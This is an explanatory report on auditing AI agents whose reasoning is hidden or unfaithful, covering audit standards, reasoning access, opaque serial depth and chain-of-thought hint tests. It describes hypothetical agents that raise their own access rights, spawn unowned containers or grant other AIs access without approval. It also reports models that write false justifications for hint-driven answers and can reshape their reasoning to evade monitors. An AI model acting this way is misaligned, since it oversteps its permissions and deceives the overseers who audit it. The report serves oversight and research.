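# Auditing AI agents that do not explain their reasoning

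## What an audit of an AI agent has to establish

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as databases, e-mail or payment systems. Companies use agents to pay invoices, change code and answer customers. Usually two companies are involved: the provider, which makes the model or the agent, and the deployer, which uses it in its own business. An audit of an agent is an independent check of whether the agent followed the deployer's policies and the law. There are usually records of what the agent did, but there may be no record of why, or only a text that the auditor has to decide whether to believe.

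### How an agent gets from a goal to an action

An agent that pays suppliers starts with an instruction from its deployer, such as to pay the invoices due this week and ask a manager about anything over €10,000, and a list of tools that the model may use. The model receives both as text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. A reasoning model, which its provider has trained to work through a problem before answering, first writes a working text called the chain of thought. There it might compare the invoice with the purchase order and write that the supplier's bank details have changed. Then it writes a tool call, which is a request to another system in a fixed format, such as an order to pay €9,800 to a certain account. Software outside the model carries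 out the request and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

An auditor of conventional payment software can open the program and find the line that stops payments above €10,000. A language model has no such line; it turns incoming text into probabilities through long chains of multiplication and addition, using billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights file can read the numbers, but none is labelled as a payment limit, and whatever the model has learned about limits may be spread across many of them.

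The chain of thought is in plain language and affects what follows, because the model computes each new word from the words before it. But a computer does not execute its sentences as it would a program, so a model can write that it needs a manager's approval and then issue the payment without it. The text also leaves out the arithmetic between one word and the next. An auditor therefore has to investigate how far the chain of thought affected a particular payment.

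ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, has published an article on agents that uses a hypothetical case to illustrate the problem. An agent assigned to improve a system's performance rewrites a configuration script and raises its own access rights for 30 minutes. The auditors later find no ticket or human approval, only a log line recording that access was raised temporarily to complete the task. The article concludes that auditors must now be able to explain why an action occurred as well as who did what. That is a large demand, and it helps to compare it with what companies and their auditors ask for when a person acts.

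### How a company checks conduct

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) describes the usual division of labour in its Three Lines Model. A revised version has been part of the IIA's *Statements of Position* since July 2026. According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, a summary by the advisory firm CRI, management is the first line, which owns the risks of daily business and runs the controls. Specialised risk functions, such as compliance, are the second line, which monitors and challenges management. Internal audit is the third line and gives independent assurance without taking on management's responsibilities. The finance department would therefore run the invoice agent, the compliance function would question its permissions, and internal audit would test whether the arrangement works. The board is above all three lines, and the IIA holds it ultimately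 accountable for governance.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its standard for audits of internal control over financial reporting, *AS 2201*, also requires the external auditor to assess whether the company's board or audit committee understands and exercises its oversight. The auditor may rely on work by internal auditors and other staff, but never on work by people with low objectivity, however competent they are.

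Much of this checking concerns controls, the procedures that prevent errors or catch them. A control's design is sound if it would prevent or catch errors when performed as intended. Its operation is sound if people and machines performed it that way over the period. Suppose a manager must approve every payment above €10,000. The design fails if the agent can split a €16,000 invoice into two payments of €8,000, and the operation fails if the manager approves every request without opening it.

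A record of approvals does not establish that human review worked in practice. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US body for the audit profession, notes that a reviewer's sign-off gives little or no evidence by itself that the review was effective, so auditors typically look at the steps the reviewer took to find and investigate differences. Corporate Board Member's *When The Audit Trail Is Only An Algorithm* (2026), an article by a former deputy chief auditor at IBM, describes human reviewers who often simply confirm what the algorithm has already decided. This is one practitioner's observation, with no figures on how often it happens, but it is the first thing to check when a deployer cites a "human in the loop".

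An auditor aims for reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute confidence, so no audit proves that nothing went wrong. Under *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish audit supervisor IAASA's version of the international standard on audit evidence, the auditor reaches this level of confidence by obtaining "sufficient appropriate audit evidence" to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, meaning its relevance to the point at issue and its reliability.

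The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on the same subject, gives general rules on reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence only from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives through others, and originals are more reliable than copies. Under both standards, more evidence of the same poor quality does not make up for that poor quality. A thousand chains of thought from one agent all come from the same source, so if that source is unreliable, collecting more of them adds very little.

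These standards govern audits of financial statements, so they apply directly to an agent that posts invoices to the ledger. For an agent that answers customers, a company borrows the concepts because they are the best developed ones available. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes the international standards, opened a consultation on revising them in August 2026 with its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). The draft redefines audit evidence for a digital environment and strengthens the requirements for judging reliability. The board chose principles over rules for particular technologies, so this revision will probably not include a special rule on machine-written reasoning, and auditors will have to apply the general tests themselves.

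### The four audit questions

Suppose that the invoice agent has paid €9,800 to a supplier whose bank details changed the day before. An auditor has four things to establish:

1. What did the agent do? Which account received the money, when, and after which other tool calls?
2. Did the action comply with policy, and who was responsible? Was the payment within the agent's permissions, who granted those permissions, and did anyone have to verify the new bank details?
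3. Why did the agent do it? Did it pay because the invoice matched an order, or because an e-mail from a fraudster contained an instruction to pay? Did the sum fall just below the approval limit by chance?
4. How will the agent act in cases that nobody examined, such as next month's invoices or a type of fraud that has not yet come up?

The questions call for different evidence. A bank statement is strong evidence of what happened but no evidence of why. Auditors see this in ordinary work too. IAASA's example is a document, such as a bond, that is direct evidence that an asset exists but not necessarily of who owns it or what it is worth. For the same payment, a company can therefore have adequate evidence of what an agent did but inadequate evidence of why.

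Not every audit needs to answer all four questions. Many policies do not mention reasons, so a payment above the limit without approval is a breach whatever the agent's reason for making it. Reasons matter for compliance when a rule depends on them, as rules against discrimination often do, or when a law gives someone a right to an explanation. They also matter when correcting problems, because a company that does not know why an agent made a wrong payment may fix the wrong thing.

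How much evidence is adequate also depends on risk. Under AS 1105 the auditor should obtain more evidence as the risk increases, and *ISA 330*, the international standard on responding to risks, requires more persuasive evidence the more heavily the auditor relies on a control. The PCAOB does not ask auditors to test controls whose failure could not plausibly lead to a material misstatement. For an agent that files meeting notes, a log and an occasional spot check may be enough. An agent that can send money to new accounts needs much more. If the auditor cannot get enough evidence on some question, the deployer can still lower the risk, for instance by removing the agent's permission to pay new accounts.

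Financial auditors are least familiar with the question about unexamined cases. Their opinion on internal control applies as of a particular date. Under AS 1105, if they pick items for being large or suspicious, they may not project the results to the whole population. A proper sample supports a conclusion about the population it came from, but that population does not include next year's invoices, and the provider may have replaced the model by then.

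### Why an account alone is not enough

Asking people why they did something is the easiest way to find out, and auditors do it constantly. They call it inquiry, but they do not rely on it alone. The PCAOB states that inquiry of company personnel, by itself, is not enough to support a conclusion that a control is effective. IAASA adds a distinction that matters for agents. Inquiry may produce evidence of a misstatement, but inquiry alone does not ordinarily establish that there is none. The US SEC staff statement *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* lists "only performing inquiries" among auditors' failures in responding to fraud risk.

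The rule on inquiry covers information from persons, so it does not strictly apply to an agent. The agent's chain of thought and its stated rationale (the explanation it gives users or reviewers for what it did) fit better under another heading in AS 1105, information that the company produces. The auditor has to test such information for accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over it. The result is much the same under either heading, in that the text counts as evidence but needs support from another source. In another of ISACA's hypothetical cases, an agent gives a second AI assistant access to a knowledge system without formal approval and explains that "Access was necessary to complete the user's requested objective." The same explanation would fit almost any grant of access, proper or improper.

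The rule exists partly because people lie and partly because honest people can be wrong about themselves. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews the psychological literature on this second problem and adds some small experiments. In one, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

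In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some pairs were chosen to make a particular answer to a later question more likely. For example, "ocean" and "moon" were meant to prompt "Tide" when students were asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. The students could recall the pairs, but almost none gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

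Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons judge which causes would plausibly produce such a choice and report those, rather than recalling the process. Their accounts are accurate when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible. This is a problem for an auditor, because people will give a plausible explanation whether or not it is the true one. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes later experiments on "choice blindness", in which participants pick the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters sometimes hand them the other face, and participants then explain why they preferred it, even though they had rejected it.

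People can sometimes report accurately what influenced their choices. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own predictions of what would sway people were no better than the participants' reports. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best counter-evidence. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices. Within each participant, the reported and estimated weights had an average correlation of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of hypothetical homes and 0.57 in a study of real films. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of those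 choices, which suggests that participants were doing more than guessing from their own behaviour.

The two results are compatible. Morris and colleagues gave participants the list of attributes, and a report on nine listed attributes cannot reveal the influence of an unlisted tenth. Position on the table was such a factor in the stocking test. A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that the stocking test concerns the causes of a decision, whereas introspection is properly about the process of deciding. That may be a good defense of introspection, but it does not help the auditor much, because an auditor who asks why a payment went out is asking about causes.

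Auditors had already sensibly concluded that a person's account is useful and often right, but needs corroboration. Researchers have found comparable omissions in the written reasoning of language models, so there is no reason to treat that reasoning more leniently.

### Whether opaque agents are any worse than staff

An audit has never required access to the decision process. Companies have always audited people whose brains they cannot read and whose explanations they do not fully trust. But hidden reasoning is a bigger problem with an agent than with a clerk, because an auditor has much else to work with when the subject is a person.

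An agent's identity is less stable than an employee's. The clerk who approved a payment in March is the same person in September, with a personnel file, but an agent may keep its name while the provider changes the underlying model. Agents can also create more identities. ISACA describes a hypothetical agent that starts hundreds of software containers, each with its own credentials and no recorded owner, which disappear before the company's access-review tools can register them.

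Sanctions also affect human clerks and AI agents differently. The risk of dismissal, and perhaps prosecution, helps deter a clerk from faking an approval even before an auditor arrives. A deployer can restrict an agent or switch it off, but this is closer to a repair than a punishment, and auditors should not assume that it deters the agent. The people who configured and approved the agent can still face sanctions, which is one reason an audit has to trace responsibility to a named person.

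An employee can testify under oath, with a penalty for perjury, and a lawyer can confront the employee with old e-mails. A deployer can ask an agent about last month's payment, but making that payment normally did not change the model's weights, so they contain no memory of it. The model generates a new answer from whatever records the questioner supplies.

Finally, companies separate duties among employees, so that one person enters a payment and another releases it, because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment and may not agree to steal together. But two agents that run on the same model share their weights, so a forged invoice that gets past one may well get past the other, in which case the second approval adds less protection than it seems to.

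The first advantage of auditing an agent is that its work can be recorded more completely than a person's. A deployer can store every input an agent receives and every tool call it makes, while nobody can store everything a clerk reads, types and says in a working day. Auditors who watch staff at work learn only about that moment, and the PCAOB warns that being observed may change how people perform the task. With an agent's full records, auditors may then be able to examine every item instead of a sample, which AS 1105 allows where automation makes it practical. This works only if someone has turned on the recording and protected the records.

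The other advantage is that an auditor can rerun an agent's case a hundred times with the same version of the model and the same inputs. An auditor cannot do this with a clerk, who would remember the first time. The auditor can then change one detail, such as the supplier's name, and see whether the payment still goes through. This resembles what auditors call reperformance, the independent repetition of a procedure, but it can also show what made a difference, more directly than an interview with an employee can. However, according to Corporate Board Member, AI systems can give different outputs on each run even when they work as designed. Repetition therefore shows how often an agent takes an action in a given case, but does not reproduce the one decision under audit.

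A well-recorded agent can leave better evidence of what happened than a clerk does. Responsibility is harder to establish for the agent, unless the deployer has assigned an owner to every permission. Neither one's own account of its reasons is enough, so an auditor can check the clerk's against motive, messages and colleagues, and the agent's against repeated runs. The hardest comparison concerns cases that nobody examined. Employers have long experience of how people behave in unfamiliar situations, but far less with any particular model, which may be a few months old. The volume of an agent's work makes this problem worse, because an agent that misreads a rule can apply the mistake to every supplier in a single afternoon, while a clerk would get through a modest pile of invoices before someone noticed.

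## How much of an agent's reasoning a company can see

A deployer that wants to check an agent's reasoning first has to get hold of it. The reasoning starts as computation inside the model and may reach the auditor as a few lines in a log, and each stage leaves something out. For the €9,800 payment to a supplier with new bank details, the stages might look like this (the wording is invented):

| Stage | What it might contain | Who usually has it |
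|---|---|---|
| Internal computation | Billions of intermediate numbers, including the probability of asking a manager instead of paying | Nobody, unless whoever runs the model saves them |
| Raw chain of thought | "The bank details changed yesterday. The amount is under €10,000, so I can pay without approval." | The provider, or the deployer if it runs the model itself |
| Reasoning summary | "Comparing the invoice with the purchase order and the approval limit." | The deployer, if its software requests and saves it |
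| Stated rationale | "I paid this invoice because it matched the order." | The deployer |
| Stored log | The tool call, account, amount, time and result | The deployer or the company that sold it the agent |

Information about an agent's reasoning is first lost as the model writes its chain of thought. If the model gives "pay" a probability of 55% and "ask" 45%, and the software picks "pay", the text contains the same word as it would have if "pay" had a probability of 99%. An auditor therefore cannot see from the text that the decision was close.

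The summary in the example contains nothing false, but it leaves out the changed bank details, which a fraud investigator would most want to know. The person or software writing a summary has to decide what matters before anyone knows what the audit will be about. That selection makes a summary weaker evidence than a copy, and auditors already rank copies below originals.

An agent usually writes its stated rationale for a reader, often after taking the action it explains, such as sending a payment. The deployer's software logs only what it was set up to save, which may be just the tool call. If nobody turned on the setting to save the agent's reasoning, the deployer can lose it even when the provider was willing to supply it.

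### What the providers hand over

OpenAI withheld the raw chain of thought from users when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the unedited text. By 2025, according to their developer documentation, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered summaries of their main models' reasoning in place of the raw text. Anthropic's documentation states that a different model writes the summary.

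All three companies could also return reasoning data in encrypted form. The deployer's software sends the encrypted block back with its next request so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning, but the deployer cannot read it. An auditor cannot read archived blocks either, unless the provider agrees to decrypt them. OpenAI's interface stored responses for 30 days by default, which is too short for an annual audit. Such settings change from one model version to the next, so a deployer should check the terms for the version it runs and keep a dated copy.

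According to *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026), the strongest closed models still hide their chain of thought behind an API, the interface a customer's software uses to call the model. The API for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna returns summaries of the chain of thought.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1. A company that runs such a model on its own computers receives the whole chain of thought and decides how long to keep it. Much outside research on written reasoning uses open models for this reason. A company that needs the original text for audits has a good reason to consider an open-weight model, although it then has to store and secure the text itself, and the model may be less capable.

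Providers have a commercial reason to keep reasoning secret, because competitors can use a model's output to train their own, a practice known as distillation. The US government and American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of distillation campaigns that include copying reasoning steps (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*). OpenAI reported stronger protections against unauthorised distillation with its GPT-6.2 models (thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

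But hiding the raw text seems to give only partial protection. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the visible outputs and reasoning summaries of GPT-5.6 Luna. Qwen's success rate on AppWorld, a test of multi-step tasks in simulated apps, rose from 7% to 48%. In a separate experiment with an open teacher model, copying the teacher's actions alone raised the rate from 7% to 18%, and adding short summaries of its reasoning raised it to 35%. The summaries evidently contained much that was useful for the task. But an auditor needs to know what determined the teacher's actions, and these results do not establish that the summaries reported it.

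Another reason for withholding the text is to keep training pressure off it. If a provider rewards a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to write acceptable-looking text without changing what it does. Customers who could read the raw text would complain about some of it, and the provider would be tempted to train the model to write something more presentable. OpenAI says it aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but it has admitted doing so by accident with some models. Its analyses found no clear reduction in monitorability (how well a reviewer can predict or detect a behaviour of interest from what the agent writes and does), but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

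This is a good reason not to train on the text, but a weaker reason to withhold it from auditors. A provider could show an auditor the reasoning behind a disputed payment under a confidentiality agreement and never use the auditor's reaction in training. Even a government body has had to accept conditions on access. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the UK's AI Security Institute to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. An ordinary deployer has less bargaining power than the institute, so it should settle access to reasoning before signing a contract.

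### Agents bought from another company

Many deployers buy a finished agent from a software vendor, which buys access to a model from a provider. The reasoning summary then goes to the vendor, and the deployer may see only a list of paid invoices.

The deployer may also not see the prompts, which are the standing instructions that the vendor gives the model. Suppose the vendor instructs the agent not to bother managers unless absolutely necessary. This could explain why the agent did not ask about the changed bank details, but a summary might leave it out. An auditor who has the prompt can at least compare it with the deployer's policy, regardless of what the model wrote. The deployer may also not see the agent's plan, if it makes one, or any messages between models inside the product.

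A vendor may fairly treat its prompts as a trade secret, but it could still keep old versions, let an auditor inspect its prompts, and tell the deployer when it changes the prompt or the underlying model. If it refuses all of this, the deployer has only the payments and its own records of what it gave the agent. It can check whether the payments complied with policy, but it has almost no evidence of why the agent made them.

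### Reasoning that never becomes text

Even a deployer with the entire chain of thought would not see all of an agent's reasoning, because the text leaves out the calculations the model performs before producing each word. These calculations pass through a stack of layers, each working on the results of the layer below, and a readable word appears only after the last layer.

Opaque serial depth measures how much hidden reasoning is possible. It is the length of the longest chain of computation, with each step needing the result of the previous one, that does not pass through readable text. Checking 500 invoices side by side adds no depth because no check depends on another.

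As a simplified example, suppose a problem has 300 steps, each depending on the one before, and a model has 100 layers that can each do one step. The model cannot finish the problem before it writes its next word, so it has to write intermediate results in the text, where a reviewer may find them. A model with 300 layers could do all the steps and write only the answer.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah introduced the concept in 2026, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has since proposed a more exact version. It counts elementary operations instead of layers, because designers do not agree on what a layer is. For a standard model its estimate is roughly:

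depth = number of layers × (4 × log₂ of the model's width + log₂ of the text length + 17)

The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each word or word fragment, and both logarithms are rounded up. With 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 fragments, each layer contributes 4 × 12 + 17 + 17 = 82 operations, so the depth is 4,920. If the model writes a thousand words of ordinary reasoning, the depth is still 4,920, because the count restarts at each readable word. If it instead passes its internal numbers into the next round of computation a thousand times without turning them into words, the depth is about 4.9 million.

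Redwood Research found no open-source model with a readable chain of thought whose depth exceeds 17,000. Models that reason in unreadable numbers would therefore be very different from present ones. The measure also applies to systems of several agents, where written notes between agents do not add to the depth, but internal numbers that agents store or exchange do. A deployer can ask its vendor which of these the agents use without having to understand the rest of the design.

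A model with a low depth can still write dishonest reasoning. Redwood Research says that its measure ignores training choices that could make the chain of thought much easier or harder to interpret. A reviewer also cannot use the measure to predict how much an agent will write on a particular occasion. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no chain of thought, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. These runs used the highest reasoning settings, so a deployer cannot assume that paying for more reasoning will always produce text to audit.

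### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

A model can gain depth without more layers by applying the same layers several times before it produces the next word. This design is called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer (a transformer is the standard type of language model). Sixty layers applied twice have about the depth of 120 layers applied once, or 9,840 operations in the example above. The design is attractive because it can take less computing power. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less.

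In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used such a technique in Astra and that the model would therefore reveal less of its thinking. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the move was "potentially reckless". Wildeford pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July.

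Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model. Astra still writes a chain of thought, and OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep it legible. Pachocki agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons other than changes in architecture. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report on monitorability.

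The best argument for Pachocki's position is that reusing layers is much like adding them. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an essay written the day after the first report, relays the point that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once. Its author suspects that the looped model may even be slightly easier to monitor, because reusing the same weights restricts what the second pass can compute. On this view, looping should not cause alarm by itself, since nobody treated a moderate increase in the number of layers as a scandal before.

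The number of layers is fixed when a company builds a model, but it may be possible to raise the number of loops later. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, objected that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now. Critics such as Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worried more that other companies might copy the technique and go further.

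Published research gives mixed evidence on how far the number of loops could be increased. According to the same essay, a 3.5-billion-parameter model called Huginn trained with up to 32 loops and could run with 64, but other researchers found that performance became unpredictable beyond the number used in training. Loopie, the largest published looped model at the time, used only two. The essay's author had not read most of these papers and relied on an AI model's summary of them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how closely Astra resembles these models.

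Doubling a model's depth may also matter more than it sounds. Geoffrey Irving, whom the essay quotes, reports that specialists in circuit complexity think a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low. The essay also cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do without writing anything down. If so, twice as many layers would allow tasks about six times as long. Its author has little confidence in the exact figure and expects loops to add less than new layers do, so the estimate is better treated as a reason to measure the effect than as a forecast for Astra.

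Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) report the most direct test in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. They used Ouro, a family of small open models with an adjustable number of loops. They gave the models questions along with a user's correct guess at the answer, and had a second model check whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the guess. In some runs they also told the models to hide that reliance. The score is the share of guess-assisted correct answers for which the second model found an acknowledgement, adjusted for answers the tested model would have got right anyway.

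When the researchers told the smaller Ouro model to hide its use of the guess, going from four loops to eight cut the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The scores stayed roughly stable on the other five types of task. The models answered about as well as before on most tasks, so more frequent failure doesn't fully explain the drop. But Wang and colleagues found no evidence that looped models were systematically harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth.

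These findings fit the view that depth matters more than looping, but they come from models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, far smaller than commercial ones. Redwood Research says it is unclear why Astra is less monitorable, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of the cause. Pachocki's assurance is specific enough that an outsider with access to the design could test it. Until someone does, deployers have only the provider's word, and that assurance applies only to the current setting. It would be sensible to ask OpenAI and other providers to report the depth of each version and to give notice before increasing it.

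### Why newer models write less down

Two months after the dispute, OpenAI published its own account of why reasoning is becoming less legible. Pachocki and 14 co-authors (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied two properties that they treat as proxies for monitorability. One is how much a model can do without a chain of thought. The other is controllability, which is how well a model can change its written reasoning on instruction. A model that scores high on the first has less need to write, and one that scores high on the second could, in principle, write what a reviewer wants to see. The study covers OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to Inc. Russia, and examines four factors:

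- **Pretraining.** This is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Models that predict better can do more without writing their reasoning down.
- **Architecture.** Some changes to a model's design also improve reasoning without text.
- **Reinforcement learning.** This can make the chain of thought more controllable.
- **Model-generated data.** Training on text that other models wrote can have the same effect.

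The pretraining factor is the hardest one to avoid, because a provider could decide against loops but is unlikely to give up better predictions. The purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity, a measure that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next word. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity: GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and Pachocki expects new abilities to appear as models reach 0.68 to 0.7. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, LessWrong, 2026) collects further evidence that models built on better predictors can do more without written reasoning.

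Some changes to a model's architecture add to the decline, according to the study Pachocki co-wrote. This somewhat qualifies his claim in September that the decline happened without any such change, though that claim may well be true.

OpenAI's models have quickly become better at altering their reasoning when instructed to. In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Financial Express reports that in OpenAI's later tests on chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI accepts that such models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

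Pachocki and his co-authors call their two measures imperfect proxies. A model that can rewrite its reasoning on request does not necessarily do so unasked, and Inc. Russia reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor. The study therefore does not establish that Astra deceives its reviewers. The researchers still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, and OpenAI has no obvious commercial interest in exaggerating that.

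Any model upgrade can change the audit evidence available to a deployer. An invoice agent that used to write three paragraphs about a changed bank account may write one line or nothing after the upgrade, while still paying the same invoices correctly. A control that depends on someone reading those paragraphs would stop working without an error message. Before switching, the deployer should compare how much the old and new versions write on the same cases.

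A company may also have some choice in how much of an agent's reasoning it can see. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, so it costs more and takes longer. The extra cost and delay may be reasonable for an agent that can send money to new accounts, provided that the extra text includes the actual reasons for its payment decisions.

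## Whether written reasoning names what decided the action

A deployer that has an agent's full chain of thought still needs to know whether it contains the factors that determined the action. Researchers call this property faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 definition, under which an explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the model's true reasoning process.

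An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it convinces readers, without being faithful. Suppose the invoice agent writes that it paid the €9,800 because the invoice matched the order. The invoice did match, and most reviewers would accept that as a reason. But if the agent would have paid without any order, because an e-mail told it to, the explanation is unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful when the action is wrong. For example, an agent may write "the e-mail says to pay at once, so I will" and then pay a fraudster for exactly that reason.

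Even researchers often treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought in a model or data set treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the 27 papers on autonomous systems, 17 did.

### How the hint test works

Nobody can look up a model's true reasons, so researchers plant a reason and check whether the model reports it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, followed the usual procedure:

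1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint at a different answer, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases acknowledge the hint.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and switches to the hinted answer on 200 of them. If 50 of those 200 chains of thought mention the hint, the faithfulness rate is 25%. Because the other 800 questions are excluded, the rate measures how often the chain of thought mentions a hint that swayed the model, but not how easily hints sway it.

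Some of the 200 switches would have happened without the hint, because a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and in those cases there was no influence to report. One correction assumes that random switches fall equally on all the other options. With four options, the hint names one of the three that the model did not choose at first. If 80 answers moved to the other two, about 40 probably reached the hinted option by chance as well. That leaves about 160 switches caused by the hint, and 50 out of 160 is 31%.

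This correction can be too small. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that a model may have ruled out some options and be guessing between the rest. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions without any hint. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. For its own experiments, METR switched to mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are very hard to guess.

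### The first results and the false justifications

Turpin and colleagues began this line of research in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young describes it, they attributed answers to authority figures, or gave the models sample questions whose answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning did not mention these influences. Nisbett and Wilson's stocking test had much the same result, in that position affected people's choices but nobody mentioned it. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay critical of how others use this research, says the experiment refutes the simple picture that the question determines the chain of thought and the chain of thought alone determines the answer.

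Turpin and colleagues tested models that wrote out their reasoning because a prompt told them to. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (April 2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought can still be incomplete. Rewarding the models for good results raised the rates modestly before the improvement stopped.

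In a further experiment, the Anthropic researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints, but according to Young they mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of cases. Exame reports that they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers instead. A false reason is worse for an auditor than a missing one, because an auditor may notice that a payment has no stated reason but can accept a false one and stop investigating.

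Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, looked for the stage of training at which such justifications appear. They used OLMo-3, an open model whose developer has published versions from successive stages of training. After training on example answers, the model followed hints most often and was most open about doing so. It often worked out the correct answer, noticed that the hint gave a different one and wrote that it was deferring to the hint. After the next stage, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others, OLMo-3 followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct a derivation of the hinted answer and present it as its own insight. The final stage, reinforcement learning, did not significantly change this.

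This evidence covers one family of models, and the description of the justifications comes from reading transcripts by hand. Still, it suggests that a provider training a model to give better answers can unintentionally make it less transparent about its reasons.

### Results with newer models

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Five kinds of written hint, all pointing to a wrong answer, led the models to switch answers 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint's influence in 69.7% of these cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size barely predicted its rate.

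DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure in Anthropic's study. Young gives three likely reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment. Young also counted the same cases by a second method, which searched for keywords such as "professor" and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The two methods disagree considerably:

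| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
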